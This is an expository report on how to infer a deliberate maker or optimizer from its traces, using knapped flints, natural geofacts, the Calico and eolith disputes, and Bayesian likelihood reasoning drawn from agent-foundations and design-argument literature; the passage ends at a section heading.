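# Inferring an Optimizer from Its Effects: Stone Tools, Eoliths and Formal Measures of Agency

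## What the inference claims and how evidence bears on it

Inferring an optimizer from its effects means examining an object or other arrangement of matter and concluding that a process was aiming at that result. Archaeologists draw this inference whenever they call a stone a tool. Its best-known form in philosophy is the design argument, which William Paley illustrated with a person who finds a watch on a heath and reasonably concludes that a watchmaker built it. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are, have tried to state the inference exactly.

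Suppose a flint found in a gravel bed has a sharp edge and a row of small scars down one side. A person may have knapped it, meaning struck it with another stone to detach sharp flakes, or a flood may have thrown it against a boulder. To judge whether a person made it, the finder needs to know how often knappers produce such a stone, how often nature does, and how likely it was that anyone was knapping there. Looking like a tool is not enough, because rivers, frost and landslides also break flint.

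### Terms

An *optimizer* is a process that reliably brings about outcomes that rank high on some ordering, such as one that places sharper edges above blunter ones. It need not have a mind. An *agent* is an optimizer that chooses its actions for their expected effects, so it would act differently if those effects changed. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, base their definition of agency on that last condition. They give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water, but it is not an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

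Some optimizers are not agents. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, classes a tree as an optimizing system, because it keeps growing towards full size after someone cuts off branches, but not as a goal-directed agent. How broadly the term "optimizer" should apply is unsettled. Flint also counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, and the research group Dovetail, in *Defining optimization*, writes that agent foundations has no accepted formal definition of optimization yet. This hardly matters when inferring what chipped a stone, since a knapper and a flood differ greatly under any definition.

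An *artifact* is an object that someone made or modified on purpose. A *geofact* is a naturally broken stone that resembles one. The flint is left over from a process that stopped long ago. The inference is about that process, since the flint itself is neither an optimizer nor an agent.

Two more terms are central to the formal literature. The *target* is the set of outcomes that the supposed optimizer was aiming at, which for a knapper is roughly stones with a usable cutting edge. The *baseline* is the probability distribution over outcomes expected without an optimizer, which here means the gravel that water, ice and gravity would leave by themselves. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) defines optimization power as the improbability, in bits, of the baseline producing an outcome that ranks at least as high as the actual one. It represents the target as a preference ordering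 and the baseline as a measure over possible outcomes. The investigator supplies both, and can get either wrong. A loose definition of "usable edge" includes a lot of ordinary breakage, and a baseline that omits some common natural process makes ordinary stones look remarkable.

### Three rival explanations

Unguided physical processes are the first explanation to consider, because they are always at work. *The Calico Site* (Haynes, 1973) traces what they could do to chert, a flint-like rock, in an ancient gravel deposit in California. Frost, roots and solar heating crack the outcrop into angular pieces. These fall and slide down steep slopes, then tumble for two to four miles in water and mudflows alongside tough igneous cobbles, the same sort of rock that knappers choose for hammers. After burial, neighbouring stones press against the pieces, and erosion may start the cycle again. None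 of these processes depends on whether the resulting piece can cut. If they alone shaped the stones, tool-like pieces should grade into plain rubble, and Haynes found this gradation among the Californian stones.

Blind selection also lacks foresight, but its effects accumulate. Variants arise, some last longer or leave more copies, and after many rounds the survivors fit their circumstances closely. Natural selection is the standard example. Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Optimization* that a familiar creationist argument overlooks this process when it objects that shaking a box of atoms will never produce a rabbit. The objection is true of shaking, but rabbits arose through cumulative selection. Blind selection requires a population of things that copy themselves with variation. Flints don't copy themselves, so it can't explain the flints in the gravel bed, though it would be the leading candidate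 for an unfamiliar organism.

The remaining explanation is that an agent shaped the object. If so, the object's features should serve the target, and features that took effort should appear where they help. This prediction is firmer when we know more about the agent. Archaeologists know a good deal about what knappers wanted and how they got it, but we can't predict anything in particular from an agent that might want anything.

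### Why improbability settles nothing by itself

Nature may have produced a stone even if it would hardly ever produce one like it. As the philosopher Sober explains in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, an observation refutes a theory that rules it out, but not one that only makes it improbable. The chance of drawing the seven of hearts at random from a normal deck is 1 in 52, and drawing it gives no reason to suspect the deck. The same is true of much smaller probabilities. Every exact sequence of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of one in 2 to the power 1,000, and one of those sequences has to come up.

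An observation can support a hypothesis even if the hypothesis makes it improbable. In an example Sober borrows from the statistician Richard Royall, a servant fetches one of two urns. In one urn 2% of the balls are white, and in the other 0.0001% are. A white ball is unlikely from either, but it is 20,000 times likelier from the 2% urn, so drawing one is strong evidence for that urn. The general rule, called the *law of likelihood*, is that evidence favours one hypothesis over another if and only if it is more probable under the first. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly the evidence favours the first hypothesis, and is the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

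Fitelson, Stephens and Sober apply the rule to a real case in *How Not to Detect Design*. Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic official in New Jersey, was responsible for deciding fairly which party came first on the ballot. He put the Democrats first in 40 of 41 elections and maintained that he had drawn lots. With fair lots, the probability of exactly 40 Democratic first places is about 1 in 54 billion. If a cheating official would put his own party first 95% of the time, allowing for occasional caution, the probability is about 26%, so the likelihood ratio in favour of cheating is around 14 billion. A particular jumbled sequence of 20 Democrats and 21 Republicans would also have been very improbable under fair lots, at 1 in 2.2 trillion, but it would not have been evidence of cheating, because cheating would have made it far more improbable still.

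Fitelson and colleagues direct this point against William Dembski's "explanatory filter", a procedure that accepts design once regularity and chance have failed. The filter has no step for estimating how probable the observation would be if design were the cause. A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* raises a similar objection to the essay's claim that highly optimized events are strong evidence for optimizers. If any optimizer that might be present would reach at least 100 bits, the commenter observes, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. Similarly, if only expert knappers could have reached a gravel bed, a crudely battered flint found there may be evidence against their having made it. This objection does not apply to eoliths, the crude flints that some archaeologists once took for the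 earliest tools, because their supposed makers were beginners. But beginners' work would also probably look more like natural breakage.

### Bayes' rule and the base rate

The law of likelihood gives the direction and strength of the evidence. It does not give the probability that the flint is an artifact, which depends also on how plausible that was beforehand. Bayes' rule combines the two. Write A for "a person knapped this stone", N for "nature broke it" and E for the evidence. In odds form the rule is:

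P(A | E) / P(N | E) = (P(A) / P(N)) × (P(E | A) / P(E | N))

In words, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a certain pattern of scars appears on 80% of knapped stones and on 1 in 1,000 natural ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.001, or 800. If only 1 stone in 100,000 in this bed is knapped, the prior odds are 1 to 99,999, and multiplying by 800 gives posterior odds of about 1 to 125. A marked stone picked from the bed still has only a 0.8% chance of being an artifact, because ten million stones from the bed would include 80 marked stones that were knapped (out of 100 knapped stones) and about 10,000 marked stones that were natural.

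At an old campsite where 1 stone in 10 is knapped, the same mark on an identical stone would give a probability of nearly 99% that it was knapped. Antarctica is the opposite extreme. *What can lithics tell us about hominin technology's 'primordial soup'?* (Eren, Lycett and colleagues, 2025) discusses 14 stones from the Transantarctic Mountains, shaped like flakes, cores, choppers and other tools, which archaeologists would probably accept as tools had they been found elsewhere. No primate colonized Antarctica in the Pliocene or Pleistocene, so the prior odds that these stones are artifacts are practically zero, too low for any realistic likelihood ratio to overcome.

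The natural rate of the mark matters as much as the base rate and is easy to underestimate. Eren and colleagues argue that nature makes far more sharp flakes than archaeologists assume. In one experiment they review, handlers led two elephants 50 times over a bed of 4,300 pebbles and cobbles. The trampling produced 94 flakes longer than a centimetre, and real herds may cross the same gravel for thousands of years. If the invented mark occurred on 1 natural stone in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, its likelihood ratio would fall from 800 to 80, and the chance that a marked stone is an artifact would fall from 0.8% to 0.08%.

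More marks can strengthen the inference. Two marks with a ratio of 800 each would give a combined ratio of 640,000, enough to raise the probability that the stone from the 1-in-100,000 bed was knapped to about 86%. But multiplying the ratios is valid only if the marks are independent both among natural stones and among knapped ones. A natural stone that has tumbled for miles and picked up one tool-like scar is more likely than most to have picked up another.

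Haynes faced a real version of this problem at Calico in the Mojave Desert, where Louis Leakey and Ruth Simpson had excavated chipped stones. He put the deposit at about 500,000 years old, far older than any accepted trace of people in the Americas. By 1968 Leakey and his associates had judged about 200 pieces to be man-made, out of many thousands. Haynes wrote that with so much battered chert, it would be surprising *not* to find a few pieces that resemble artifacts. Under the invented numbers, one would expect about ten marked stones among 10,000 purely natural ones, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 22,000. Finding some marked stones in a big deposit is therefore almost certain whether or not anyone ever worked there, so the likelihood ratio for that finding is close to 1. Haynes proposed comparing the proportion of artifact-like pieces in each size class with the proportion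 in similar gravel elsewhere.

Hardaker (2009), a later defender of the site, made that kind of comparison in *Calico Redux*. He examined more than 70,000 fractured pieces, nearly all from the main pits, and estimated that broken stone was perhaps hundreds of times denser there than in the test and control pits nearby. He argued that a natural process that crushed stone should have affected the whole deposit. This is the right form of argument, but the baseline is weak because the two control pits cut mostly through different sediment with less chert, as Haynes had already pointed out. Most archaeologists still regard the Calico stones as geofacts.

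### Equifinality

Sometimes the rival explanations predict nearly the same thing. Archaeologists use the term *equifinality* for cases where different processes produce the same observable result. In Haynes's example, a rounded cobble pressing against an edge of chert can leave a row of flake scars that nobody can distinguish from a knapper's work.

Animal bones provide the most thoroughly argued example of different causes leaving the same evidence. Munro and Bar-Oz (2004), in *Debating Issues of Equifinality in Ungulate Skeletal Part Studies*, describe how this happens. Hunters tend to carry off the parts of a carcass with the most meat, marrow and grease. Many of those parts, such as ribs and vertebrae, are soft bone, which gnawing and weathering destroy first. Either way, the dense, meatless foot bones stay behind, so a heap of them might result from hunters' choices or from gnawing or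 weathering.

Archaeologists disagree about how serious a problem equifinality is. Rogers (2000), in *On Equifinality in Faunal Analysis*, modelled transport and destruction and found that they produce different outcomes, which conventional statistics had been too weak to separate. He considers "equifinality" the wrong word for results that are only similar, and worries that using it encourages colleagues to give up. According to Munro and Bar-Oz, R. Lee Lyman replies that archaeologists have always used the word for similar results and that it has led them to refine their methods.

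The disagreement is about whether the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 or only close to it. If it is exactly 1, a thousand more bones of the same kind add nothing, and only a different kind of evidence, such as cut marks or tooth marks on the bone surface, can help. If it is 1.2, a single bone is almost useless as evidence, but 50 independent bones give a combined ratio of about 9,000. Some archaeologists now estimate such probabilities directly. *Employing Bayesian Probability Theory to Diverse Applications Relevant to Archaeology* describes models that learn from large reference samples of known origin, including marks on bone, and then give each unknown specimen a probability instead of a definite classification.

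Caputo's ballots also show equifinality. Fitelson and colleagues mention the possibility that he honestly spun a roulette wheel on which only the double zero stood for "Republican". An American wheel has 38 pockets, so the probability of 40 Democratic first places in 41 spins is about 37%, somewhat higher than the 26% for a man who cheats 95% of the time. The ballots alone therefore cannot show that he cheated rather than used such a wheel. Background knowledge that officials do not innocently choose such devices excludes the wheel, and it enters the inference through the prior odds.

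### Finished traces and running processes

Someone watching Caputo could have tested the roulette wheel explanation by repainting the pockets and seeing whether the Democrats still came first. Archaeologists can't run a test like this on a flint, because they can't go back and alter the event that made it. They can smash new stones, or have elephants trample them, to learn how often each process leaves a given mark, which improves their estimate of the likelihood ratio.

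Yudkowsky's measure applies to a piece of the world that has already been optimized, and scores how improbable its final state is. Flint explicitly contrasts this with looking at whether a system still reaches its target after a disturbance. If someone removes a few walls from a half-built house at night, the builders put them back. A program that finds the square root of two by repeated correction will still find it if someone overwrites its estimate halfway through.

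An investigator can also choose what evidence to collect by disturbing the system. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley may follow the same path as one a robot is guiding there, in which case watching them won't tell them apart. In Flint's example, the investigator puts a barrier across the slope. The unaided ball stops, while a capable robot lifts its ball over. A single well-chosen obstacle can move the likelihood ratio far from 1.

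Stone tools are the remains of a process that has ended, so this report first covers the marks of knapping, the study of whole collections and natural look-alikes. It then covers attempts to measure such evidence when the maker or its goal is unknown. Tests that disturb a process, and the choice between modelling it as an agent or as a mechanism, come later because they work best while the process is still running.

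## The marks of a deliberately struck stone

Flint is fine-grained and has no layers to split along, so cracks spread through it regularly and a practised knapper can predict where they will go. Holstrom-Loving (1994), in *Some criteria for recognizing stone artifacts*, points out that the same regularity lets natural forces produce stones that look like artifacts. A broken flint may show evidence of force (something struck or pressed it hard), of control (someone chose where and how to strike) or of use (someone cut or scraped with it). These do not always occur together. A flint broken by a falling rock shows force without control, a knapper's waste flake shows control but no use, and a naturally sharp flint that someone used to cut meat may show use without control.

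### How a blow detaches a flake

The knapper takes a block of flint, called the *core*, and hits it with a hammerstone on a fairly flat surface close to an edge. This surface is the *striking platform*. A hard, rounded hammer touches it over a small circle. A ring-shaped crack opens around the circle and spreads into the stone as a widening cone, much like the cone of glass that an airgun pellet knocks out of a window. Engineers call this a Hertzian cone. Li and McPherron (2025), in *Reconstructing hammerstone size flake by flake*, give the standard formula for the radius *a* of the circle of contact:

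a = (3PR / 4E*)^(1/3)

Here P is the load, R is the radius of the hammer, and E* is a combined measure of the stiffness of hammer and core. Because of the cube root, doubling the radius of the contact area with the same hammer takes eight times the load. Bigger hammers leave bigger ring cracks, and Li and McPherron found that an archaeologist can estimate the size of the hammer from the crack on a flake.

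The angle of the cone depends on the material, not the strength of the blow. In ordinary soda-lime glass it is about 136°. In *Introducing platform surface interior angle (PSIA) and its role in flake formation*, McPherron, Abdolahzadeh and colleagues looked for the same angle on the platforms of flakes, measuring from the point of impact to the two ends of the platform. The angle averaged about 136° both on glass flakes from controlled experiments and on flint flakes knapped by hand.

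Near an edge, the crack soon leaves the path of the cone. It runs almost parallel to the outer face of the core until it breaks out, and a flake comes off. The flake is bigger if the hammer lands further from the edge or the angle between the platform and the core's outer face is larger.

The flake keeps a piece of the platform at one end. Just below it, on the inner face, part of the cone survives as a swelling called the *bulb of percussion*. Ripples spread from the point of impact, and fine radial lines point back towards it. Often a small chip has also come off the bulb, leaving a bulbar scar. The core has a matching hollow, with a dent (the negative bulb) where the flake's bulb was. The outer face of the flake was once the surface of the core, so it shows either cortex (the stone's weathered rind) or the scars of earlier flakes.

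### How frost, heat and slow pressure break flint

Water in small cracks expands as it freezes and widens them, and the stone falls apart when the ice melts. In deserts, hot days and cold nights make the minerals in a stone expand and contract by different amounts until it cracks. Both kinds of fracture start inside the stone, and Holstrom-Loving reports the signs by which Dick Stapert of the University of Groningen recognised them. An internal fracture can leave a bulb in the middle of the broken face, whereas a blow from outside always leaves the bulb next to the point of impact. The face may also be rough and stepped instead of smooth. These signs are harder to see on coarse-grained rock.

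Slow pressure is harder to rule out. When the rock above a bed of flint wears away, the lighter load lets the flints expand and crack. Neighbouring stones then press flakes from the new edges. The heavy pressure inside a mudflow can detach flakes with large bulbs and crushed platforms, much like those from a hard hammer. Archaeologists have even found stones in France that volcanic explosions flaked, many quite elaborately.

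One natural break also makes the next more likely. A rounded cobble is hard to break because it has no edge to strike, but once something splits it, the fresh edges chip easily. Haynes argued that weathering could give the chert at Calico a suitable edge at the outcrop, after which that edge was much more likely to be flaked on its way downhill.

### Platform, bulb and edge angle

The American archaeologist Leland Patterson published an influential list of criteria for identifying stone worked by people in 1983. The list included a remnant of the striking platform, a bulb and ripples, which are evidence of force, as well as an acute edge angle and the scars of earlier flakes. Patterson gave more weight to several marks occurring together than to any one of them.

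The bulb is the best known of these marks, and it is easy to make without a knapper. Li and McPherron detached flakes by dropping steel balls of 28 to 261 grams onto the edge of plate glass. A ball dropped from 1.18 metres landed at 4.8 metres per second, within the range of 4.28 to 4.93 that other researchers had measured for a knapper of intermediate skill. A pebble falling off a low bank reaches the same speed, and the physics is the same whether a person or a natural fall supplies the load. However, the experimenters had prepared the glass with a suitable edge of 65°, so their results do not show how often natural falls detach flakes.

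A bulb beside a point of impact is therefore strong evidence against frost as the cause, but weak evidence against a rockfall or a flood. It shows that something struck the stone near an edge, or pressed on it very hard, but not whether anyone did so deliberately.

The edge angle has a similar weakness. Knappers prefer an acute angle between the surface they strike and the face they want to remove flakes from, because flakes come off more easily there, but this is also true in a landslide. Angles are more useful when an archaeologist compares their distribution across a whole collection, as Alfred Barnes did in the 1930s, though this method can't establish whether a single find was deliberately struck.

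Few researchers have counted how often such marks appear on natural stones. Peacock did so in 1991 with 50 artifacts from two known sites in England and 50 geofacts from another. According to AcaWiki's *Distinguishing between artifacts and geofacts*, a summary of the study, seven of eleven general attributes identified the artifacts:

- a prominent bulb
- radial lines
- a bulbar scar
- no cortex on the outer face
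- two or more earlier scars on the outer face
- earlier scars running parallel to the flake's axis
- a negative bulb on the outer face

Neither ripples nor a faceted platform is on the list. With samples this small, a mark that occurs on nearly 6% of natural stones would still have a 1 in 20 chance of being absent from all 50. The study therefore cannot distinguish a natural rate of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 1,000.

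The first three attributes on Peacock's list come from the blow that detached the flake, and the last four concern what happened to the core before that blow. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of all seven as if they were independent would greatly exaggerate the case for a knapper.

### Several flakes in sequence

Where two scars overlap, the later one cuts into the earlier one, so an archaeologist can often work out the order in which the flakes came off. On some early cores, the knapper struck a flake from one face, turned the core over, and used the fresh scar as the platform for a flake from the other face. Repeating these steps along the edge left it wavy. Holstrom-Loving regards such an edge as characteristic of hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives.

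The order in which flakes were removed is informative, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that tumbling stones have knocked eight flakes off one edge, and that each flake was equally likely to come off either face. The chance that the flakes alternate perfectly between faces is 1 in 128. If half of all knappers who remove eight flakes from such an edge alternate perfectly, the likelihood ratio is 64 in favour of a knapper. The eight bulbs do not change this ratio, because both explanations involve eight successful blows. Tumbling stones would also have to hit one short stretch of edge eight times at a workable angle without smashing it, which makes the natural explanation less likely still.

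However, the number of scars on a stone does not always equal the number of blows it received. Haynes discusses a blade-like flake from Calico with bulbs on both faces. Arthur Jelinek and others had shown that a single hammerstone blow can produce such a flake from a stone of the right shape, although it would appear to need two to four. Naturally fractured stones can also look like cores for making blades, which are long, narrow flakes. Texas Beyond History mentions such pieces from a non-human context in Friesenhahn Cave, near San Antonio.

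Even a long sequence of skilful blows may have no plan behind it beyond the next flake. Moore and Perston (2016), in *Experimental Insights into the Cognitive Significance of Early Stone Tools*, tested this by using a random number generator to choose where to strike. Moore marked every usable platform on a stone, then struck the one the generator picked, removing as large a flake as he could. They repeated the procedure until the stone was small. After more than a thousand flakes from 59 stones, the results included forms like handaxes, which are tools flaked on two opposite faces, and cores that appeared to have been shaped in advance to produce a particular flake.

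Nobody had intended either result. Each flake removed leaves ridges and hollows that affect where the next one can come off, and this alone was enough to produce the shapes. Archaeologists who assume that a handaxe was the intended product may therefore credit its maker with a goal they did not have.

The experiment does not show that such cores are geofacts, because a person still found the platforms, chose the hammers and aimed the blows. Before each blow, Moore drew the outline of the flake he expected on the core, and on average the flake's side edges came within about 13% of its width from his line. This control over a single flake is enough to distinguish a knapper from a flood.

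### Control over the blow

The bulb also preserves some information about the angle of the blow. The cone points straight into the core if the hammer comes straight down on the platform, and tilts if the blow is oblique. Li, Reeves and colleagues (2023), in *Did Early Pleistocene hominins control hammer strike angles when making stone tools?*, measure this tilt by the *bulb angle*, the angle between the platform and the side of the cone. For a cone with an angle of 136°, the bulb angle should be 158° (90° plus half of 136°) after a perpendicular blow, falling to 136° if the cone tilts so far that its other side lies along the platform.

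Knappers vary this angle because it affects how the flake comes off and what size and shape it has. A perpendicular blow risks crushing the platform, while an oblique one helps pull the flake away from the core. Cosmos' *Modern tech proves Neanderthal were skilled stone tool makers* describes an experiment in which lower strike angles gave larger, heavier flakes and higher angles gave narrower, more pointed ones.

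Li and colleagues measured 486 flakes from 12 localities in East Turkana, Kenya, dating from about 1.95 to 1.4 million years ago. They asked whether the makers matched the angle of the blow to the shape of the edge and to the distance between the edge and the point of impact. The bulb angle, which they used to infer the angle of the blow, became more closely associated over time with the variables that govern flake size. Flakes made much later by Neanderthals in France showed a similar pattern. Li and colleagues conclude that toolmakers were systematically adjusting their blows by about 1.5 million years ago.

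The association between flake thickness and bulb angle grew between 1.95 and 1.4 million years ago. Failed blows leave no flakes, so even random blows would produce some association if thick flakes came off only when struck obliquely. But the physics of fracture did not change over that period, and most of the artifacts throughout were basalt, so this effect alone would not readily explain the growth. The evidence is unusually close to the definition of an agent, because it concerns whether the makers acted differently when a different action would work better. It requires many flakes, though, since a single bulb angle shows only how one blow landed.

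### Retouch and prepared platforms

*Retouch* is a row of small scars along an edge, which knappers make to sharpen, blunt or shape it. Pressure between stones can also produce a regular row along one useful edge, even though it looks purposeful. Warren's *The Study of Flint Flaking* recommends studying how flint breaks by dropping pebbles of known weight on it from measured heights. Warren found that a piece with one flat face and one rounded face flakes much more easily from the flat face, while a flat slab flakes equally well from either face.

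On the slab, the chance that all eight scars fall on the same side is 1 in 128. If the shape of the stone gives each flake a 90% chance of coming off one particular side, the chance that all eight fall on the same side rises to 43%, while the chance of perfect alternation drops to about 1 in 7,600. One-sided retouch on such a stone is therefore weak evidence of a knapper, and an alternating edge is much stronger evidence.

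Scars in a row may not be independent events. Haynes describes a piece of yellow jasper from Calico with a beak-like end and hollow, flaked edges. Three presses from a rounded pebble, each leaving a whole row of scars, would explain these features.

Warren had direct evidence that natural forces can retouch flint. When he dug in beds of flint with a trowel or a small hook, he occasionally found two stones still touching, one of them flaked along its edge with every chip in place. His best example came from a burial mound at Niton on the Isle of Wight, where G. C. Dunning broke open a lump of clay and found two flints about a millimetre apart. Pressure between them had detached a flake and then chipped its edge into a regular outward curve at angles of 70° to 85°, like the edge of a scraper.

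People had built the mound, and Warren thought they might have dug up the lump of clay with the flints already inside it. If anyone had worked the flint and thrown it away, the pieces would have separated. The find shows that nature can make a scraper edge but not how often, because the chips rarely stay in place to prove that a flint was flaked naturally. Rockfalls also produce toothed edges that resemble retouch, according to *Refits, cobbles, and fire*, a study of the Lagar Velho site in Portugal.

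Preparing a platform means trimming the core before striking it, so that the next blow will land well. It is better evidence of control than retouch because the trimming is useful only for the blow that follows. Holstrom-Loving writes that natural flakes do not usually have prepared platforms. Her survey of the Agro Pontino, a plain in central Italy, found water-worn flakes on a fossil beach about 90,000 years old. The team collected them as curiosities, then noticed that nearly all had prepared platforms, pronounced bulbs and earlier scars on the outer face, like the undoubted artifacts elsewhere in the area. A beach of well-rounded pebbles seemed very unlikely to have produced the same complicated form repeatedly.

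The argument is good, although nobody measured how often such a beach produces these flakes. It also seems to conflict with Peacock's comparison, in which faceted platforms failed to separate artifacts from geofacts. One possible reason is that simple knapping often uses whatever surface is available, so many real artifacts will lack even a mark that nature rarely makes. The mark's absence is then weak evidence against knapping, and a sample of 50 may include too few stones with the mark to show how useful its presence is.

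### Combining the marks

Each mark has a natural counterpart, so archaeologists increasingly judge marks in combination. *Refits, cobbles, and fire* treats a flake with cortex on both its platform and its outer face as more likely natural, and a flake with less cortex and more scars from earlier flakes as more likely human. Some fully cortical flakes must still be artifacts, because a knapper's first blows on a fresh cobble produce them.

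In *Comparative methods for distinguishing flakes from geofacts*, Lubinski, Terry and McCutcheon (2014) examined only two possible flakes, both from a mammoth site at Wenas Creek in Washington State. They scored the flakes on nine attributes and compared them with stone from the same sediment and with waste from modern knapping. Both looked more like artifacts than like the local natural stone. The researchers say this means archaeologists cannot easily dismiss the flakes, but does not prove that people made them. Comparison with the surrounding stone is the right way to set the baseline, but pieces that someone has picked out of a deposit are the most likely to look unusual.

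Some lists of diagnostic marks help distinguish knapping techniques, but not whether a person struck the stone at all. Touzé and Rots (2025), in *When the hammer drops*, reviewed 29 studies that together used 185 attributes to identify knapping techniques. Merging similar attributes left 82, of which only six had consistent support. A circular crack on the platform, for example, points to a stone hammer rather than an antler one. This helps an archaeologist who already knows that a person struck the flake, but it doesn't rule out a blow from a rolling cobble, which is also stone.

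The choice of comparison also matters when testing a computer classifier. In *Machine learning for stone artifact identification*, Emmitt, Masoud-Ansari and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier on photographs of 3,868 flaked artifacts and 2,901 rocks from Egypt, Australia and New Zealand. Its labels matched the original classifications on every test image, and it did better than two human analysts working from the same pictures. But about four-fifths of the rocks were basalt and none of the artifacts were, so the program could have done well partly by recognising the material. Ordinary rocks are also easier to distinguish from artifacts than geofacts are. The result is promising for sorting large collections, but it gives little guidance on a disputed flint from a bed of broken flint.

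### Traces of use

Cutting and scraping can leave tiny scars and polish on a stone's edge, which archaeologists call *use-wear*. They study it under a microscope and compare it with the wear on modern replicas used for known tasks. Convincing use-wear shows that someone used the stone, even if frost had shaped it.

Burial can also polish flint. Baillet, Leventi and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature on these alterations and found that researchers still disagree about whether rubbing or chemical change causes the polish, and have difficulty classifying and measuring it. They recommend analysing the minerals in the polish to confirm its origin. Wear confined to one working edge is stronger evidence of use than polish over the whole stone, because soil and water usually reach every exposed part.

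Use-wear also corrects a bias in favour of stones shaped like familiar tools. Holstrom-Loving notes that in the few modern societies where researchers have watched people choose stone flakes, people chose them by their edge, their size and how easily they would fit a handle. They did not usually recognise the overall shapes by which archaeologists classify tools, so a plain flake may have been exactly what its user wanted.

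### Refitting and the surroundings

Archaeologists can sometimes fit flakes back on to their core. This *refitting* recovers the order of the blows and shows that the pieces have stayed fairly close together since. Holstrom-Loving holds that refitting, like use-wear, can give unequivocal evidence in some situations. Warren's naturally flaked stones also fitted together perfectly, so a fit alone does not show that someone struck the stone. A refitted series of well-placed blows favours a knapper, especially if the flakes lie scattered around a working spot or a useful one is missing because someone took it away.

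Stone that is foreign to the local geology may also point to people, even if it is unflaked. Archaeologists call an unmodified stone that someone carried to a site a *manuport*. The criterion fails if a river or glacier could have brought the stone, and it requires good knowledge of what lies underground. In the Agro Pontino, Holstrom-Loving's team collected pebbles found away from the mapped fossil beaches, assuming that prehistoric people had carried them. Years later they noticed that many came from places close to the beaches, where buried pebble beds might have supplied them. At Calico, the excavators cited "exotic" jasper and moss agate, but Haynes replied that both are varieties of chalcedony, the local material, and may be local variations.

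The sediment around a stone can rule out some natural processes. Water slow enough to deposit fine silt cannot roll cobbles or knock them together, so fresh flakes lying in undisturbed silt need some other explanation. It could be people, floating ice, a rockfall or animals trampling stones already there. A tight cluster of flakes suggests people, because human activity tends to concentrate in particular spots, but erosion can concentrate stones too.

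Hearths and cut-marked bones nearby make it more likely that toolmakers were present, which raises the prior odds that any stone in the same layer was deliberately struck. The hearths and cut marks also need checking. Emmitt and colleagues note that people in many places used stones to hold heat in hearths and ovens, and that natural heat can also fracture rock. A cut mark on a bone is evidence that someone used a sharp edge, but it does not show which stone made the cut or whether anyone had knapped it. Stones and bones found together are also weaker evidence if they were washed in from different places, as could happen in a mudflow like the one at Calico.

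## The eolith dispute

Between about 1880 and 1930, archaeologists and geologists argued over whether people had made certain flints found in very old gravels. Supporters called these flints *eoliths*, or "dawn stones". Both sides had handled large numbers of flints and knew the usual marks of a struck stone, but they disagreed for decades about the same specimens.

The earliest claims came from France. In 1867 the Abbé Bourgeois presented flints from Miocene deposits at Thenay, which are more than five million years old by modern dating. O'Connor (2003), in *The making of the British early Palaeolithic, 1880-1960*, describes how Gabriel de Mortillet, a leading French prehistorian, accepted these flints and others from the Cantal and Portugal. He named a species of maker for each of the three finds after the person who discovered it, although nobody had found any bones of these makers.

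### Kent, Belgium and Suffolk

The British dispute began with Benjamin Harrison, who kept the village shop at Ightham in Kent. His son Edward recalls in *The Riddle of the Old Stones* that Benjamin took home two chipped brown flints from the chalk plateau in 1865 and puzzled over them for twenty years. In 1886 he picked up a flint that he called a "convincer". Two years later he consulted the geologist Joseph Prestwich, a neighbour who had helped establish around 1860 that hand-axes were very old and made by humans.

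Prestwich presented the Kent flints in three papers between 1889 and 1892. In the first two, which dealt mainly with geology, he argued that the plateau gravel was older than the present valleys, and therefore older than the river gravels where hand-axes occur. The third described the flints, which were mostly natural fragments, heavily worn and stained brown, with slight trimming along the edges. As O'Connor points out, Prestwich already had little doubt that they were tools. He asked whether their character suited their age and spent little time arguing that anyone had made them.

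Aimé Rutot, a curator at the natural history museum in Brussels, extended the claim to Belgium. He arranged crude flints from Belgian deposits into a series of industries leading up to the first hand-axes. In *Les industries primitives. Défense des éolithes* (1902), he maintained that no natural action could imitate deliberate retouch.

In 1910 James Reid Moir, who worked in his father's tailoring business in Ipswich, announced the discovery of chipped flints beneath the Red Crag, a shelly sea sand more than two million years old. The zoologist Ray Lankester supported him and introduced the finds to the Royal Society. Lankester's favourite form had a keel and a beak like an eagle's, and he named it the *rostro-carinate*. In 1914 he published an eighteen-page paper on a single specimen from near Norwich. He also begged Moir not to call the flints eoliths, because by then people associated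 the word with the disputed finds from Kent and Belgium.

### The case for a maker

Supporters of eoliths reasoned that simpler tools must have come before the hand-axe, which takes skill to make. *Eolithic Implements from the Plateau* adds that people would have broken bones for marrow with handy natural flints long before they learnt to shape flint, and that they probably discovered how flint fractures by breaking bones this way. The argument is reasonable, and even Samuel Hazzledine Warren, the geologist whose experiments did much to discredit eoliths, told Benjamin Harrison that such primitive work would fill a gap in the early history of toolmaking.

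The argument raises the prior odds that crude tools exist somewhere, but it gives little help in recognising them. *Eolithic Implements from the Plateau* concedes that flints splintered by this kind of use can seldom be told from flints that have simply been knocked about. Prestwich took the rough look of the plateau flints as support for their great age, while their great age explained why they were rough, but neither inference tests whether anyone made them.

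Supporters also pointed to recurring shapes. Harrison sorted his flints by their likely use, and Moir argued that unguided forces produce only fantastic shapes, whereas his flints fell into distinct types. Lankester thought the rostro-carinate was the best evidence because the same unusual form kept turning up. He hoped that once sceptics accepted this type as human work, the others would be easier to discuss.

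Rutot made the most detailed argument in *Toujours les éolithes* (1905). He wrote that the chipping on eoliths appears exactly where a person would want it, running along the usable part of an edge and stopping where the edge becomes too thick to use. Elsewhere on the same stone, he said, rough battering had removed the sharp points that would hurt the hand. He thought a blind force could not have sharpened one part and blunted another.

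Rutot also said that eoliths were never found in the gravel at the base of the deposits of the river Senne, which runs through Brussels, although that gravel is full of flint and quartzite. He asked why, if nature made eoliths, they turned up only in strata young enough for some intelligent creature to have existed. He listed much older gravels that ought to contain them too, including those at the base of the Eocene. This was a good test, because those gravels formed long before there were any makers, so eoliths found in them could not be tools.

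### Flints that nobody struck

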